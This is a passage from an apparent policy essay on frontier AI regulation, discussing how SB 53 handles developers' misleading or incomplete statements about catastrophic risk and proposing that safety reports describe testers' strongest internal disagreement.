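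Candour raises a similar problem. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a state could punish an outright lie. It would struggle much more with a report that is accurate but omits a worry that engineers discussed informally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. That is the right standard wherever outsiders can obtain the evidence, but they first have to know what to ask for, and often only the staff can tell them.

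Companies could include a section in each safety report describing the strongest disagreement among the testers. A regulator could require this section, and auditors could ask the testers whether it was complete. How frankly the testers answered would depend on how their managers and colleagues had treated people who had spoken frankly before.
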